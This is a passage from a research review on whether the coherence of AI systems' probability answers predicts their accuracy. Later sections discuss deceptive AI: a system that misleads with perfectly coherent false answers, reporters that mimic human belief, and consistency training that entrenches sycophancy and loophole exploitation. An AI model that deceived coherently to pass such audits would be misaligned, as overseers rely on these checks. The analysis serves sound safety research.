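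Among models with more than 15 billion parameters, the correlation between consistency under paraphrase and accuracy was 0.79. Among smaller models it was −0.51, so the more consistent ones tended to be less accurate. Six of the weakest models had almost identical scores on every benchmark, averaging 24% where guessing gives 25%. This would happen if each of them chose the same option number regardless of the question, which would also make them perfectly consistent under paraphrase.

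Paleka and colleagues also cite a 2023 study by Raj and colleagues, which found little or no correlation between consistency under paraphrase and accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. A model that has learned a misconception should repeat it however the question is worded.

Ranking systems by coherence therefore requires them to have a minimum level of competence. Paleka and colleagues excluded forecasters with a Brier score worse than 0.25, the score for always answering 50%. They did this to make the test harder, because including systems that were both very inaccurate and very incoherent would have strengthened the correlation between coherence and accuracy. But they needed the outcomes to identify those forecasters. Without outcomes, one would need another way to find uninformative systems, such as checking whether their answers change when the question does.

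### Does coherence tell us more than general ability?

Larger and better-trained systems tend to be both more coherent and more accurate. If that explains the whole correlation, there's little reason to measure coherence, because ordinary benchmarks already show which systems are more capable.

Paleka and colleagues used MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, to measure general ability. They calculated the correlation between each model's error rate on MMLU's college-level questions and its forecasters' Brier scores.

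| Predictor of the Brier score | Platform questions | News questions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MMLU error rate | 0.55 | 0.38 |
| Arbitrage measure, all ten laws | 0.62 | 0.49 |
| Frequentist measure, all ten laws | 0.85 | 0.66 |

Coherence predicted accuracy better than MMLU scores did on both sets of questions. Because coherence has the higher correlation with accuracy, some of that correlation would remain after adjusting for MMLU scores, however strongly coherence and MMLU scores are correlated. This is the best evidence that coherence measures more than general ability.

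But the difference is small compared with the uncertainty. Eight models prompted in two ways make at most 16 forecasters. With 16, the 95% range for a correlation of 0.62 is about 0.18 to 0.85, and for 0.55 it is about 0.07 to 0.82. The true uncertainty is larger, because two forecasters built on the same model aren't independent.

MMLU is also a rough measure of forecasting ability. A forecaster needs recent information and good judgment about evidence, and a fixed exam tests neither well. Paleka and colleagues note that a stronger model can have a worse Brier score because its training data ended earlier. It would be fairer to compare coherence with each system's score on past forecasting questions, which might predict accuracy better than MMLU did. Paleka and colleagues attribute part of the correlation between coherence and accuracy to better models being better at both tasks, and say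 that their small selection of forecasters may not represent future ones.

In JevBench, the rank correlation between a model's number of parameters and its coherence was 0.48, so size alone doesn't explain coherence either. In one pair of models with the same teacher, the smaller model was more coherent but much less accurate. With 48 million parameters, it scored 69.6 for coherence and was right 55.8% of the time. The larger model, with a billion parameters, scored 64.1 and was right 82.3% of the time.

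### Systems of similar ability

Someone choosing an AI judge usually has a short list of good systems and wants to know which is best. In the two studies that allow a comparison among good systems, the correlation between coherence and accuracy falls sharply.

| Study | All systems | Systems of similar ability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ramaswamy and colleagues | 0.91 (24 judges) | 0.12 (highest-scoring cluster) |
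| Feng | 0.64 (21 models) | 0.27 (14 decoders) |

Ramaswamy and colleagues say their method's main limitation is that it cannot separate top models. Among the ten judges with Elo ratings above 1200, the more consistent judge had the higher rating in 23 of the 45 possible pairs, which is no better than chance. The highest-rated model ranked fifth for consistency. Consistency still correlated with rating at 0.74 among the weakest models and 0.76 in the middle group, so the score may help someone choosing between small, cheap models.

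JevBench's decoders had accuracies between 82.4% and 89.2%, while their coherence scores ranged from 64.2 to 83.9. The more coherent decoder was the more accurate one in 54 of the 89 pairs that differed in accuracy, or 61%. This result depends heavily on OpenThai-SystemOne, which came last on both measures. Without it, the correlation between coherence and accuracy falls from 0.27 to 0.09. The correlation is higher, at 0.48, when the Brier score is used instead of accuracy, but with 14 models it would have to be about 0.54 to make luck an unlikely explanation.

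Some of this fall is unavoidable, because when systems are nearly equal, the real differences between them shrink while the measurement noise stays the same. The noise in JevBench's accuracy scores may be considerable. GPT-5.6 Sol disagreed with the official answer on seven of 48 sampled questions, and Feng attributed all seven to ambiguous questions. The low correlations mean that using coherence to choose among similar systems is often little better than guessing, but because of this noise, they don't prove that coherence is useless for that purpose.

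Andrews and Sarkar's result suggests otherwise, since their 15 systems had very similar Brier scores and coherence still ranked them in nearly the same order. However, those systems differed greatly in general ability, from Mistral Small 3.2 to Claude Opus 5. They had similar scores because stock returns are hard to predict, so the result doesn't show what coherence would add among equally capable systems.

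Another way to hold ability roughly constant is to compare a system with a more coherent version of itself. Yuan and colleagues trained a method that revises GPT-5.1's forecasts. Over three training runs, the squared gap between 1 and the sum of the probabilities for an event and its opposite fell by about 89%, and the Brier score on the original questions fell from 0.152 to about 0.138. But shifting both probabilities equally so that they sum to 1 would by itself lower the average Brier score for an event and its opposite by a quarter of the squared gap, or about 0.012, so much of the gain could come from that adjustment. Earlier, Paleka and colleagues made a forecaster more coherent but did not reliably make it more accurate.

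*Evaluating LLMs Without Oracle Feedback* (Chen, Yin and Tsang, 2025) describes a small test of actual selection. Four models labelled texts from ten datasets, and the method chose the model that agreed most often with a simpler "student" model. This measures agreement between models, not coherence, and the student needed some labelled examples. The method picked the most accurate model on six of the ten datasets, and its choices were on average 1.4 percentage points less accurate than the best available. But it picked Gemini 1.5 Flash every time, so always using that model would have given the same results.

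## Do an AI system's incoherent answers mark its wrong ones?

An AI system's incoherent answers are more likely to be wrong than its coherent ones, so checking for incoherence is a reasonable way to choose which answers a person should review. But in a study of financial questions, 60% of the wrong answers passed a consistency check.

In the human experiments, coherence weighting worked best when it weighted people by their coherence on the question at hand. The closest match for AI is using incoherence to flag a single system's weak answers.

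### Large gaps go with large errors

The clearest favourable evidence comes from Potash, who made 130 comparisons per system between the residual and the direct answer's error, both in log-odds. The residual is the gap between the direct answer and the answer implied by the system's own components.

| System | Rank correlation, residual and error | Average error, residual up to 0.1 | Average error, residual above 0.5 | Comparisons above 0.5 | Their share of total error |
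| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.62 | 0.25 | 0.56 | 2 | 3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.50 | 0.24 | 0.65 | 4 | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.53 | 0.29 | 0.75 | 16 | 25% |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.57 | 0.24 | 1.15 | 20 | 38% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.49 | 0.41 | 1.68 | 25 | 44% |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.55 | 0.21 | 0.85 | 26 | 41% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.89 | 32 | 44% |

(The last column follows from Potash's averages.)

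In every system, larger residuals went with larger errors, and the error on incoherent answers was 2.2 to 4.8 times the error on coherent ones. Checking only Gemini's 25 most incoherent comparisons, 19% of the total, would have covered 44% of its error. The same rule would have flagged two comparisons for GPT-6.1 Sol and covered 3% of its error. The flag is therefore most useful for the less coherent systems.

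Part of the correlation is arithmetic, because a residual can't exceed the sum of the direct and implied answers' errors, and the direct answer enters both quantities that Potash correlated. If those errors were independent and normally distributed with the same typical size, the rank correlation would be about 0.37 with no other link between incoherence and error. Haiku's 0.40 is close to that, while GPT-6.1 Sol's 0.62 is well above it.

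An arithmetic check for incoherence still catches real errors, but it misses those that affect both answers equally, such as a misreading of "usually", because they leave no residual.

The mix of questions probably raises the correlations too. Across the seven systems, direct answers were off by 0.09 on average when the records gave every number, and by 0.69 when they gave the evidence only in words. Residuals were also mostly larger on the second kind. Some of the correlation may therefore reflect only the difference between easy and hard questions, which a tester could often tell apart by reading them.

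### A flag does not say which answer to keep

One of Potash's questions concerned 300 batteries from two production lines, some charged slowly and some fast. The systems had to give the chance that a battery would keep its capacity if someone charged it slowly, whichever line it came from. DeepSeek answered 0.6735, the success rate among the batteries that had been charged slowly. That rate is misleading because technicians chose slow charging more often for one line than for the other. DeepSeek's answers to the component questions were all correct and implied 0.605, the right answer. In this case, the contradiction exposed a real mistake.

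Incoherent answers don't mark the wrong ones in every AI system. On Gemini's incoherent comparisons, the implied answer was closer to the truth 64% of the time. The figure was 50% for GLM and Grok, 38% for DeepSeek despite the battery question, and 28% for Haiku. DeepSeek's errors on these comparisons were mainly in its estimates of the hidden fact, such as whether a source was careful, and those errors carry over to the implied answer.

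Without correct answers, nobody can tell which kind of system they have. When a residual is large, sending the question to a person or another method is safer than replacing one of the system's numbers with the other.

### Most wrong answers can be consistent

*When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (Zhang, Gondara and Novikova, 2026) examined how many wrong answers a consistency check would let through. The study used 200 questions from each of four financial question sets. Three were multiple-choice exams for financial analysts and market technicians, and the fourth, FinQA, requires calculations from financial tables. AI systems altered the questions in up to ten ways, such as shuffling the options, translating the question or adding irrelevant text, with three variants of each kind. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 then answered the originals and the variants, which gave 23,170 observations.

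This study measures only one part of coherence, whether answers stay the same under rewording. It doesn't test whether probabilities add up or multiply correctly, and those laws best predicted accuracy when researchers compared whole systems.

Zhang and colleagues scored each set of four answers, the original and its three variants, from 0 (all different) to 1 (all the same). They counted a score of 0.8 or more as highly consistent.

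| Answers | Right | Wrong | Total | Error rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Highly consistent | 19,579 | 1,213 | 20,792 | 5.8% |
| Less consistent | 1,577 | 801 | 2,378 | 33.7% |
| All | 21,156 | 2,014 | 23,170 | 8.7% |

Less consistent answers were almost six times as likely to be wrong as more consistent ones, so inconsistency is a useful warning. A person who checked all 2,378 less consistent answers would find 801 errors, compared with about 207 in a random selection of the same size, but two thirds of the answers they checked would be right.

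By contrast, consistency is only weak evidence that an answer is correct. Discarding the inconsistent answers lowers the error rate from 8.7% to 5.8%, but the 1,213 errors that remain are 60% of the total, because nearly 90% of the answers are consistent.

Potash showed that incoherent answers have larger errors, and Zhang and colleagues showed the same for inconsistent answers. Neither result implies that coherent answers are right. The coherent answers in Potash's study still had average errors of 0.21 to 0.41 in log-odds, and for GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, nearly all of the error was in answers that would pass a threshold of 0.5.

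Zhang and colleagues also report that 77.7% of the consistent errors repeated the same wrong answer in every variant, which they treat as evidence of a stable preference for the wrong answer. But the percentage seems to be the share of consistent errors that came from multiple-choice questions. With four answers to a multiple-choice question, the score is 1 if all four agree and 0.59 if one differs, with nothing in between, so all four must agree for the score to exceed 0.8. The 942 errors behind the 77.7% match the total for the three multiple-choice sets (248, 317 and 377), and the remaining 271 match the number in FinQA.

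For the same reason, it is not surprising that the results hardly changed when they raised the threshold from 0.6 to 1. This doesn't affect the main finding that 60% of the errors were highly consistent. That share ranged from 48% on the easier analyst exam to 83% on FinQA.

The 23,170 observations come from 800 questions, so each question appears about 29 times on average. A small number of questions that the systems always get wrong could account for many of the consistent errors, and the uncertainty is larger than it would be with 23,170 independent observations.

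### Why wrong answers repeat

A system will often repeat a mistake when it doesn't notice that it lacks a fact. Wu and Xiao (2026), in *When Local Definitions Are Missing*, give the example of a contract that defines "Trademarks" as only the names in an attached list. A system that sees the clause about reporting misuse of the Trademarks, but not the definition, will apply the word's everyday meaning. Nothing in the clause suggests another reading, so asking again produces the same answer.

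One test used 761 questions with invented vocabularies for a trading desk and a restaurant group. When it wasn't given the definitions, DeepSeek V4 Flash got 229 questions wrong, and on 93 of those (41%) it repeated the same wrong answer in all ten further attempts. Disagreement among the attempts was a weak sign of a wrong answer. Its AUROC was 0.62, where 0.5 is guessing and the score is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer shows more disagreement than a randomly chosen right one. For familiar words with a new meaning, the AUROC was 0.56.

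Giving a system the missing information can make its own signals more useful. The AUROC of Jev's confidence score, for detecting Jev's own errors on these questions, rose from 0.64 without a definition to 0.82 with a short explanation of the term. (The explanation also changed which questions Jev got wrong, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable.)

Consistency is also weaker evidence of correctness when the questions are hard. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed 265,000 answers that 53 computer science students had collected, mostly from GPT-4.1-family models, with 50 attempts at each question. The rank correlation between a model's agreement with itself and the correctness of its most common answer ranged from 0.20 to 0.59. On graduate-level science questions, GPT-4.1 gave the same answer in at least 80% of its attempts in 77% of cases, and 48% of those answers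 were wrong. Its overall error rate was 52%, so its consistent answers were only slightly more likely to be right than its answers overall.

GPT-4.1 is an old model, so the trend across models matters more than its own results. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, compared nine sizes of Qwen and Llama models on science and trivia questions. Larger models made far fewer errors that varied between attempts, but about as many errors that repeated, or slightly more. Flagging inconsistent answers would therefore catch a smaller share of mistakes as systems improve.

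The same paper reports that consistency-based detectors do worse than guessing on the repeated errors. This is nearly true by definition, since a detector that looks for disagreement treats an error that never varies as safe.

### Errors that several systems share

Comparing answers from two systems might catch errors that each one repeats, but only if they make different mistakes. Zhang and colleagues found 159 cases in which GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 were both consistent and wrong, out of 4,264 that both answered. About 45 would be expected if the systems' failures were unrelated. Wu and Xiao found that DeepSeek V4 Flash also got wrong 78% of the questions that GPT-6 Astra got wrong, compared with an expected 29%.

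Some overlap in errors is inevitable because hard questions are hard for everyone, and two systems can miss the same question for different reasons. Ding more specifically checked whether GPT-4.1 and a Claude model chose the same wrong option on questions they both missed. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so on 10 of 14 such questions, compared with about 5 expected from their general preferences among wrong options. The match with Claude Haiku 4.5 was similar. With Claude Opus 4.7 it was 6 of 12, which could be chance.

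Tan and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion, that repeated errors are mostly specific to one model, so they built a detector that uses a second model. Their questions mainly tested factual recall, where each model may have its own gaps. Different systems may be more likely to make the same mistake on exam questions that require reasoning, or on documents that leave out a definition. No study has compared the two kinds of question directly, so this is only a plausible explanation.

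A faulty answer key would also make correct answers look like consistent errors shared across models. In Ding's data, all four models missed the same 6 of 46 questions, and Ding judged that a minority of the questions were ambiguous or had the wrong answer listed. A consistency check therefore probably misses a somewhat smaller share of errors than these studies suggest.

### Probability disagreement in fast decision models

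With models like Jev, a tester can easily check coherence on every item. In *Do System One Decisions Add Up?*, Joy (September 2026) tested Jev and Laya, an open model of the same type, to see whether their incoherent answers are more likely to be wrong. The 2,500 examples included factual questions to be sorted by type (TREC) and digital assistant requests to be sorted by purpose (CLINC150 and MASSIVE).

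Joy obtained the probability of each label in two ways. One was to ask about all the labels at once. The other was to ask for the probability of each broad category, such as banking, and of each label within that category, then multiply the two. The product rule requires the results to match. Joy measured the disagreement on a scale from 0 (identical probabilities) to 1.

| Task | System | Accuracy of direct answer | Disagreement when right | Disagreement when wrong |
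| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TREC | Jev | 72.2% | 0.146 | 0.130 |
| CLINC150 | Jev | 91.0% | 0.272 | 0.374 |
| MASSIVE | Jev | 83.3% | 0.178 | 0.242 |
| TREC | Laya | 28.8% | 0.292 | 0.498 |
| CLINC150 | Laya | 23.1% | 0.496 | 0.619 |
| MASSIVE | Laya | 23.8% | 0.464 | 0.606 |

Disagreement was higher on the wrong answers in five of the six cases, and slightly lower for Jev on TREC. Joy describes this breakdown as exploratory. It compares only averages, so it doesn't show how many errors flagging answers with high disagreement would catch.

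The table also shows that a threshold set on one task isn't safe to use on another. Jev's correct answers on CLINC150 were about twice as incoherent as its wrong answers on TREC. Many of Jev's contradictions came from the labels rather than the answer. For example, when Jev saw all the labels, it correctly gave "pay bill" a probability of 1 for "can you help me pay my electricity bill". When it had to choose a broad category first, it favoured "utility", but the dataset files bill payments under banking. The product for "pay bill" was therefore zero, and the two-step method chose "calculator".

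As in Potash's test, which of the two answers was better depended on the system. On CLINC150, the two-step method lowered Jev's accuracy from 91.0% to 68.1% and raised Laya's from 23.1% to 44.4%.

### Confidence as a rival flag

A model's own confidence is an even easier flag to use, since it needs no extra questions. On CLINC150, Jev gave its chosen label a probability of at least 0.8 in 849 of 1,000 cases, and 28 of those were wrong. It was wrong in 62 of the other 151. Checking those 151 answers, 15% of the total, would have caught 69% of Jev's errors.

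For Jev, incoherence may add little to what confidence already shows. Li and colleagues found that Jev's probabilities for a label and its negation summed to a number that was off from 1 by 0.142 on average when Jev was unsure about the label, but by only 0.018 when it was most confident. Flagging incoherent answers would therefore mostly pick out the same answers as flagging unconfident ones. For Qwen3.8-27B, the sums of next-word probabilities were off by about 0.3 at every level of confidence, so incoherence carries information that confidence doesn't. The study didn't test whether incoherence helps to find errors.

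Verdicts show the same overlap. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao et al., 2026) had Jev compare 1,850 pairs of answers in both orders. Jev changed its verdict on 95 pairs, and its confidence was 0.9 or higher on only 3 of them. The paper then used confidence alone to decide which pairs to pass on to GPT-6 Astra, a stronger model. On 1,610 new pairs, this passed on 31%, and the combination was 0.9 percentage points more accurate than GPT-6 Astra judging every pair, at 41% of the cost. Confidence was worse at detecting Jev's errors when the worse answer had the more impressive style, with an AUROC of 0.76, compared with 0.84 on pairs with matching styles.

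## Could an AI system be coherent and still misleading?

An AI system could be coherent and still misleading, because any probability distribution passes every coherence check, whether or not it matches the world. A system that takes all its answers from a false distribution is perfectly coherent, and its errors can be detected only by checking its answers against outside facts.

### A false but coherent set of answers

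Suppose an engineer has tried to repair a failing pump. On the evidence, there is a 10% chance that the repair worked (H). If it worked, the pump has an 80% chance of running for another year (X). If it didn't, the chance is 20%. The law of total probability gives P(X) = 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.26. Now suppose an AI system answers every question as if the repair had certainly worked.

| Question | Correct probability | System's answer |
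| --- | --- | --- |
| Did the repair work? | 0.1 | 1 |
| Will the pump run for another year, if the repair worked? | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Will it run for another year, if the repair failed? | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Will it run for another year? | 0.26 | 0.8 |
| Will it stop within the year? | 0.74 | 0.2 |
| Did the repair work, and will the pump run? | 0.08 | 0.8 |
| Did the repair fail, and will the pump run anyway? | 0.18 | 0 |

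The system's answers follow the laws of probability. The probabilities of running and stopping add up to 1, the last two rows add up to P(X), and the law of total probability gives 1 × 0.8 + 0 × 0.2 = 0.8. The incoherence score and the arbitrage profit are both zero. Asking more questions won't reveal any incoherence, because by de Finetti's theorem nobody can make a Dutch book against answers that come from a single distribution.

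The system can also be coherent without being certain about the repair. For example, it could give H a probability of 0.9 and X a probability of 0.74. Given the two conditional probabilities in the table, every value of P(X) from 0.2 to 0.8 is coherent with some value of P(H).

Coherence weighting can make a panel's estimate less accurate. Suppose an honest judge gives 0.28 for the pump running and 0.76 for it stopping. Repair changes these to the correct 0.26 and 0.74, but the original answers have an incoherence score of 0.028, which at β = 10 reduces the judge's weight to 75%. The misleading system is coherent, so it keeps full weight. The panel's P(X) is then 0.57, which is further from the correct 0.26 than the plain average of 0.53.

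Outside facts can expose errors that coherence checks can't. An engineer who opens the pump and finds that the repair failed refutes the system with one observation. Waiting to see whether the pump runs gives weaker evidence, but it accumulates. Over many similar pumps, each result roughly doubles the odds, on average, that the right figure is 0.26 rather than 0.8, so five results turn even odds into about 30 to 1.

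The answers don't show why they are false. The system might be misreporting what it has worked out, or it might be mistaken, like a student who is certain that Buzz Aldrin was first on the moon.

### More coherent but no more accurate

Optimising a system for coherence can also make it more coherent without making it more accurate. Paleka and colleagues tried this with ArbitrageForecaster, a program wrapped around GPT-4o-mini. Given a question, the program writes a logically related one, such as its opposite, and asks the model for both probabilities. It then finds the coherent forecasts that are sure to score better than the model's answers, and returns the one for the original question. If the model gives an event 0.5 and its opposite 0.6, the program returns about 0.45.

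The program doesn't guarantee coherent answers. Suppose the model gives a question 0.5, a paraphrase 0.6, and a paraphrase of the paraphrase 0.7. The program then answers about 0.55 to the question and 0.65 to the first paraphrase, so the gap between them is still 0.1. The researchers therefore wrapped the program around itself, up to four layers deep. With pairs of questions, four layers require 16 model answers per forecast.

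The program became more coherent on the laws it used, and extra layers helped further. The gain was largest for complements, smaller for paraphrases and smallest for total probability. Using complements and paraphrases together improved coherence on both. But the researchers found no reliable improvement in accuracy, or in coherence on laws the program didn't use.

This doesn't contradict the guarantee that repair reduces total error, because the guaranteed gain is usually small. For answers of 0.5 and 0.6, it is 0.01 on the logarithmic score across both questions, whereas always answering 50% gives a loss of 0.69 on each. The guarantee also applies to the two answers together, but the program returns only one of them.

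Repairing an AI system's answers to make them coherent can reduce the number that are right. In *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, Dragonevskiy (2026) repaired a small model's answers to 206 sets of linked questions. Accuracy rose from 52.7% to 61.2% when the sets paired a statement with its negation, but fell from 50.0% to 46.8% when they paired two wordings of the same statement. Suppose the model gives a true statement a probability of 0.55 in one wording and 0.35 in the other. Averaging them gives 0.45 for both, which lowers the total squared error from 0.625 to 0.605 but makes both answers wrong instead of one.

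Training a system to be accurate seems to make it somewhat more coherent. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained the open-weight model Qwen3-8B on the outcomes of forecasting questions, then ran the ten checks that Paleka and colleagues designed. They had not trained it for coherence, yet its arbitrage violations fell by 15% overall. Violations of the bounds on "A and B" fell by 75%, and violations of the rule that an event can't be more likely than something it implies fell by 67%.

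The effect is uneven, though. By the frequentist measure, which tracked accuracy better in the original study, violations fell by only 4% overall, and the model became less coherent on negations. Dragonevskiy found the same problem with negations in a smaller model, Qwen2.5-1.5B. Training on facts raised its accuracy on new facts from 55% to 86%, but its median incoherence on pairs of opposites rose from 0.237 to 0.331. (This measure is half the amount by which the two probabilities miss a total of 1.)

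These results suggest that improving a system's accuracy is more likely to improve its coherence than the reverse. If so, ranking systems by coherence should work best when nobody has optimised them for coherence.

### Training for coherence

That condition may not last, because several researchers propose to train AI systems for coherence. Andrews suggests using arbitrage profit as a training penalty, while a second AI system searches for questions on which the first contradicts itself. The training would also word each problem in several ways, so that contradictions between wordings count. Andrews and Sarkar suggest basing a reward on arbitrage profit. Many training methods use a second model to estimate how good an answer is, but the linear program that finds the best bets gives an exact score.

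Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, make a broader case. They argue that many faults of language models are invisible in any single answer. A model that shifts its opinion to match each user's may look reasonable in every conversation, and the fault appears only when someone compares them. One of their proposed training objectives is to maximise:

L + λ × (average of φ)

Here L is the ordinary training objective, and φ is 0 if the answers to a set of related questions fit together and −1 if they don't. The number λ sets how much consistency counts. Pres and colleagues keep L because training on φ alone has useless solutions, such as a model so cautious that it never says anything it could contradict.

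Dragonevskiy's experiments show that this problem is real. The table starts with the original Qwen2.5-1.5B, and all the other versions were trained on facts. One group had only this training. A second group also had a penalty for incoherence, on pairs of opposites and on the same question in two formats. A third group had the penalty and an "anchor", which scored the model's probabilities against the truth on some of the linked statements.

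| Training | Incoherence on opposites | New facts right | Chains of comparisons right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.237 | 55% | 72% |
| Facts (4 runs) | 0.331 | 86% | 95% |
| Facts and penalty (4 runs) | 0.003 | 79% | 70% |
| Facts (10 runs) | 0.282 | 83% | 94% |
| Facts, penalty and anchor (10 runs) | 0.0015 | 85% | 91% |

Without the anchor, the penalty almost eliminated incoherence on opposites, but half of the runs collapsed. In some, the model gave every statement a probability of 0.5. In others, it gave extreme probabilities that agreed with one another but were no longer accurate, as in the pump example, but by accident.

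The coherence score would not have identified the good runs. One run that stayed accurate had an incoherence of 0.006, worse than the four-run average of 0.003.

The anchor mostly solved the problem. Eight of the ten runs met the stability standard that Dragonevskiy had set in advance, and another narrowly missed it. With a larger, 7-billion-parameter model, one run in four still collapsed, though a few further runs with a weaker penalty or a stronger anchor did not. The anchor needs correct answers, so the training that worked required labels.

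Training a model to be coherent makes coherence a worse measure of its accuracy, even when the training succeeds. In the ten-run comparison, the penalty and anchor together cut incoherence by a factor of nearly 200 but raised accuracy on new facts by less than two percentage points. Comparing the two groups of models by coherence would therefore greatly overstate the difference in their accuracy. Paleka and colleagues warn that a model trained on their checks could "Goodhart" them, a reference to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target.

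Consistency training can also strengthen a bad habit if the habit is itself consistent. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) trained models for consistency after deliberately inducing one of four faults in each. The training suppressed some faults that appeared erratically, such as exploiting loopholes in how a task is scored, but amplified more coherent faults, especially sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. They recommend fixing coherent faults before consistency training and checking for them again afterwards. They caution that other AI models scored many of the tests, and that deliberately induced faults may differ from those that arise naturally.

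A tester who uses coherence to compare systems therefore needs to know whether their developers rewarded it in training, because a low incoherence score is then weaker evidence of accuracy. If only some developers did so, a coherence ranking will favour their systems whether or not they are more accurate.

### Can we find out what a system really believes?

If a system's answers don't reflect what it has worked out, we might look for its beliefs in another way. In 2021 Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center called this problem "eliciting latent knowledge".

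The main example in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* is an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. One part of the system predicts what the vault's cameras will show, and to do this well it must keep track of what is happening in the vault. A second part, the reporter, reads the first part's internal state and answers people's questions, such as whether the diamond is still there. People train the reporter on cases where they are sure of the answer.

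Two different reporters would do equally well in this training. One translates what the predictor has inferred, and the other outputs its estimate of what a person watching the cameras would believe. Their answers differ only when the cameras mislead people, for example because a thief has stuck a photograph of the diamond in front of the lens. The training contains no such cases because people can't label them correctly.

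Coherence checks can't distinguish the two reporters. A person who wrongly believes that the diamond is in the vault can have coherent beliefs, so a reporter that imitates that person well will also pass the checks. This reporter is like the system in the pump example, except that its answers are based on the assumption that "the cameras show what is really there" instead of "the repair worked".

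In the talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio describes the difficulty more generally. We can normally ask a trained model about a variable only if we gave it examples of that variable during training. We have no such examples for hidden causes, which are often what we most want to know about.

In 2022 Collin Burns, Haotian Ye, Dan Klein and Jacob Steinhardt tried to get around this by using coherence to find truth inside a model. Their paper, *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, takes a yes-or-no question and feeds the model two versions, one ending in "yes" and one ending in "no". A probe, which is a simple formula applied to the model's internal activity, turns each version into a number between 0 and 1. The method then adjusts the probe to minimise:

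(p_yes + p_no − 1)² + (the smaller of p_yes and p_no)²

The first term penalizes violations of the complement law. The second penalizes a probe that always gives 0.5, which would satisfy the first. Such a probe scores 0.25, a probe that gives a statement 0.9 and its negation 0.2 scores 0.05, and one that gives them 1 and 0 scores zero.

Across six models and ten sets of questions, the probes were about 4% more accurate on average than the models' own answers, and they stayed accurate when the researchers prompted the models to give wrong answers. However, a probe that swaps true and false on every question gets the same coherence score as the original, so the method needed outside information to determine which of the two was right.

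*Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery* (2023), by Sebastian Farquhar, Vikrant Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind, proves that arbitrary features can also satisfy this formula. Take any yes-or-no property of a question, such as whether it mentions an animal. A probe that gives a question's two answers 1 and 0 when the property holds, and 0 and 1 when it doesn't, gets a perfect score. The team also added distracting features to the questions, such as the stated opinion of an invented character, and found that the method could pick up the distraction and miss the truth. They concluded that these methods find whatever feature is most prominent in the model's activity, which may or may not be knowledge.

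*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Jiaxin Wen, Zachary Ankner and colleagues, 2025) applies a more demanding version of the same idea. It searches for a set of labels that the model finds mutually predictable and that contain no logical contradictions. On three tasks, including checking answers to maths problems, models trained on these labels did as well as models trained on correct ones. But the method finds only ideas that are already prominent in the model. This leaves the problem of the reporter that imitates people, since what people would say may be as prominent in a language model as what is true.

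### Coherence in Scientist AI

The most developed proposal that combines coherence with honesty is Scientist AI, from LawZero, a nonprofit that Bengio founded. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) sets out the argument for its safety. The paper tries to show that training is unlikely to produce a misleading system, and doesn't assume that a coherence check would catch one.

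The design first rewrites its training data so that "someone claimed X" and "X is true" are different statements. A model called the Predictor then learns to estimate the probability of each statement given all the data. It can answer a question directly or by averaging over possible explanations, whose probabilities it also estimates. Training penalises inconsistencies between these probabilities. The Predictor never receives a reward for what happens after people act on its predictions, so it has no direct incentive to steer anyone.

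A dangerous Predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions. Bengio and colleagues argue that few possible Predictors do so. They prove, under stated assumptions, that the probability that training produces a dangerous one is at most C × R. R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors among those that fit the training objective equally well, and C is the most that training can multiply that share. For example, if R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million.

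The bound is useful only if those two numbers are small, and the argument that they are is theoretical. The paper also gives requirements for the step that rewrites the data, but not a finished method.

Bengio and colleagues add that a plausible-looking explanation that doesn't support its conclusion must break the laws of probability, so training would penalise it. This would catch bad reasoning, but the system in the pump example reasons correctly from a false premise. If its training data included evidence about failed repairs, its certainty that the repair had worked would fit that evidence badly and count against it. Part of the protection therefore comes from outside facts, as it does for Dragonevskiy's anchor.

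The paper acknowledges that the design doesn't fully solve the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, because a model might hold beliefs that it can't express in words. Bengio's more modest aim in the talk is a system that may withhold what it knows but will not lie.

The seven current systems that Potash tested were not trained in the way LawZero proposes. All of them contradicted themselves to some degree, and averaging over explanations brought little benefit. The probability implied by a system's own component answers was closer to the truth than its direct answer in only 39% to 49% of comparisons, and it reduced the average error for just three of the seven systems. These results are weak evidence about a system with LawZero's training, but they do show that developers can't assume the two methods will agree.

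### How hard is it to mislead coherently?

Coherence checks would plausibly still make deception difficult. Paleka and colleagues expect that a system without a consistent model of the world will have difficulty passing a wide variety of checks. Pres and colleagues similarly argue that a deceptive strategy becomes harder to sustain, and easier for an auditor to notice, as the number of consistency requirements grows.

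The number of possible contradictions grows quickly with the number of facts. Ten yes-or-no facts can combine in 1,024 ways, and a coherent system's answers must all fit one set of probabilities for those combinations. If each question arrives in a separate session, the system can't adjust its answer to fit earlier ones. In Andrews and Sarkar's test, GPT-OSS-120B wasn't perfectly coherent on 14 simple events, even though nobody had given it a reason to mislead.

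Small contradictions are weak evidence of deception when honest systems make them too. Dragonevskiy points out that checking full coherence is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. Testers can therefore check only some of the possible contradictions, and any practical system will be coherent only up to a point. A misleading system that contradicted itself about as often as honest ones would look like them on a coherence test.

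Testers can improve their chances by mixing in a few questions with known answers and using the results to learn about the system's other answers. Suppose one question in ten has a known answer and a system answers 50 questions falsely. Testers can then check about five of the false answers, and in the pump example five results were enough for odds of about 30 to 1.

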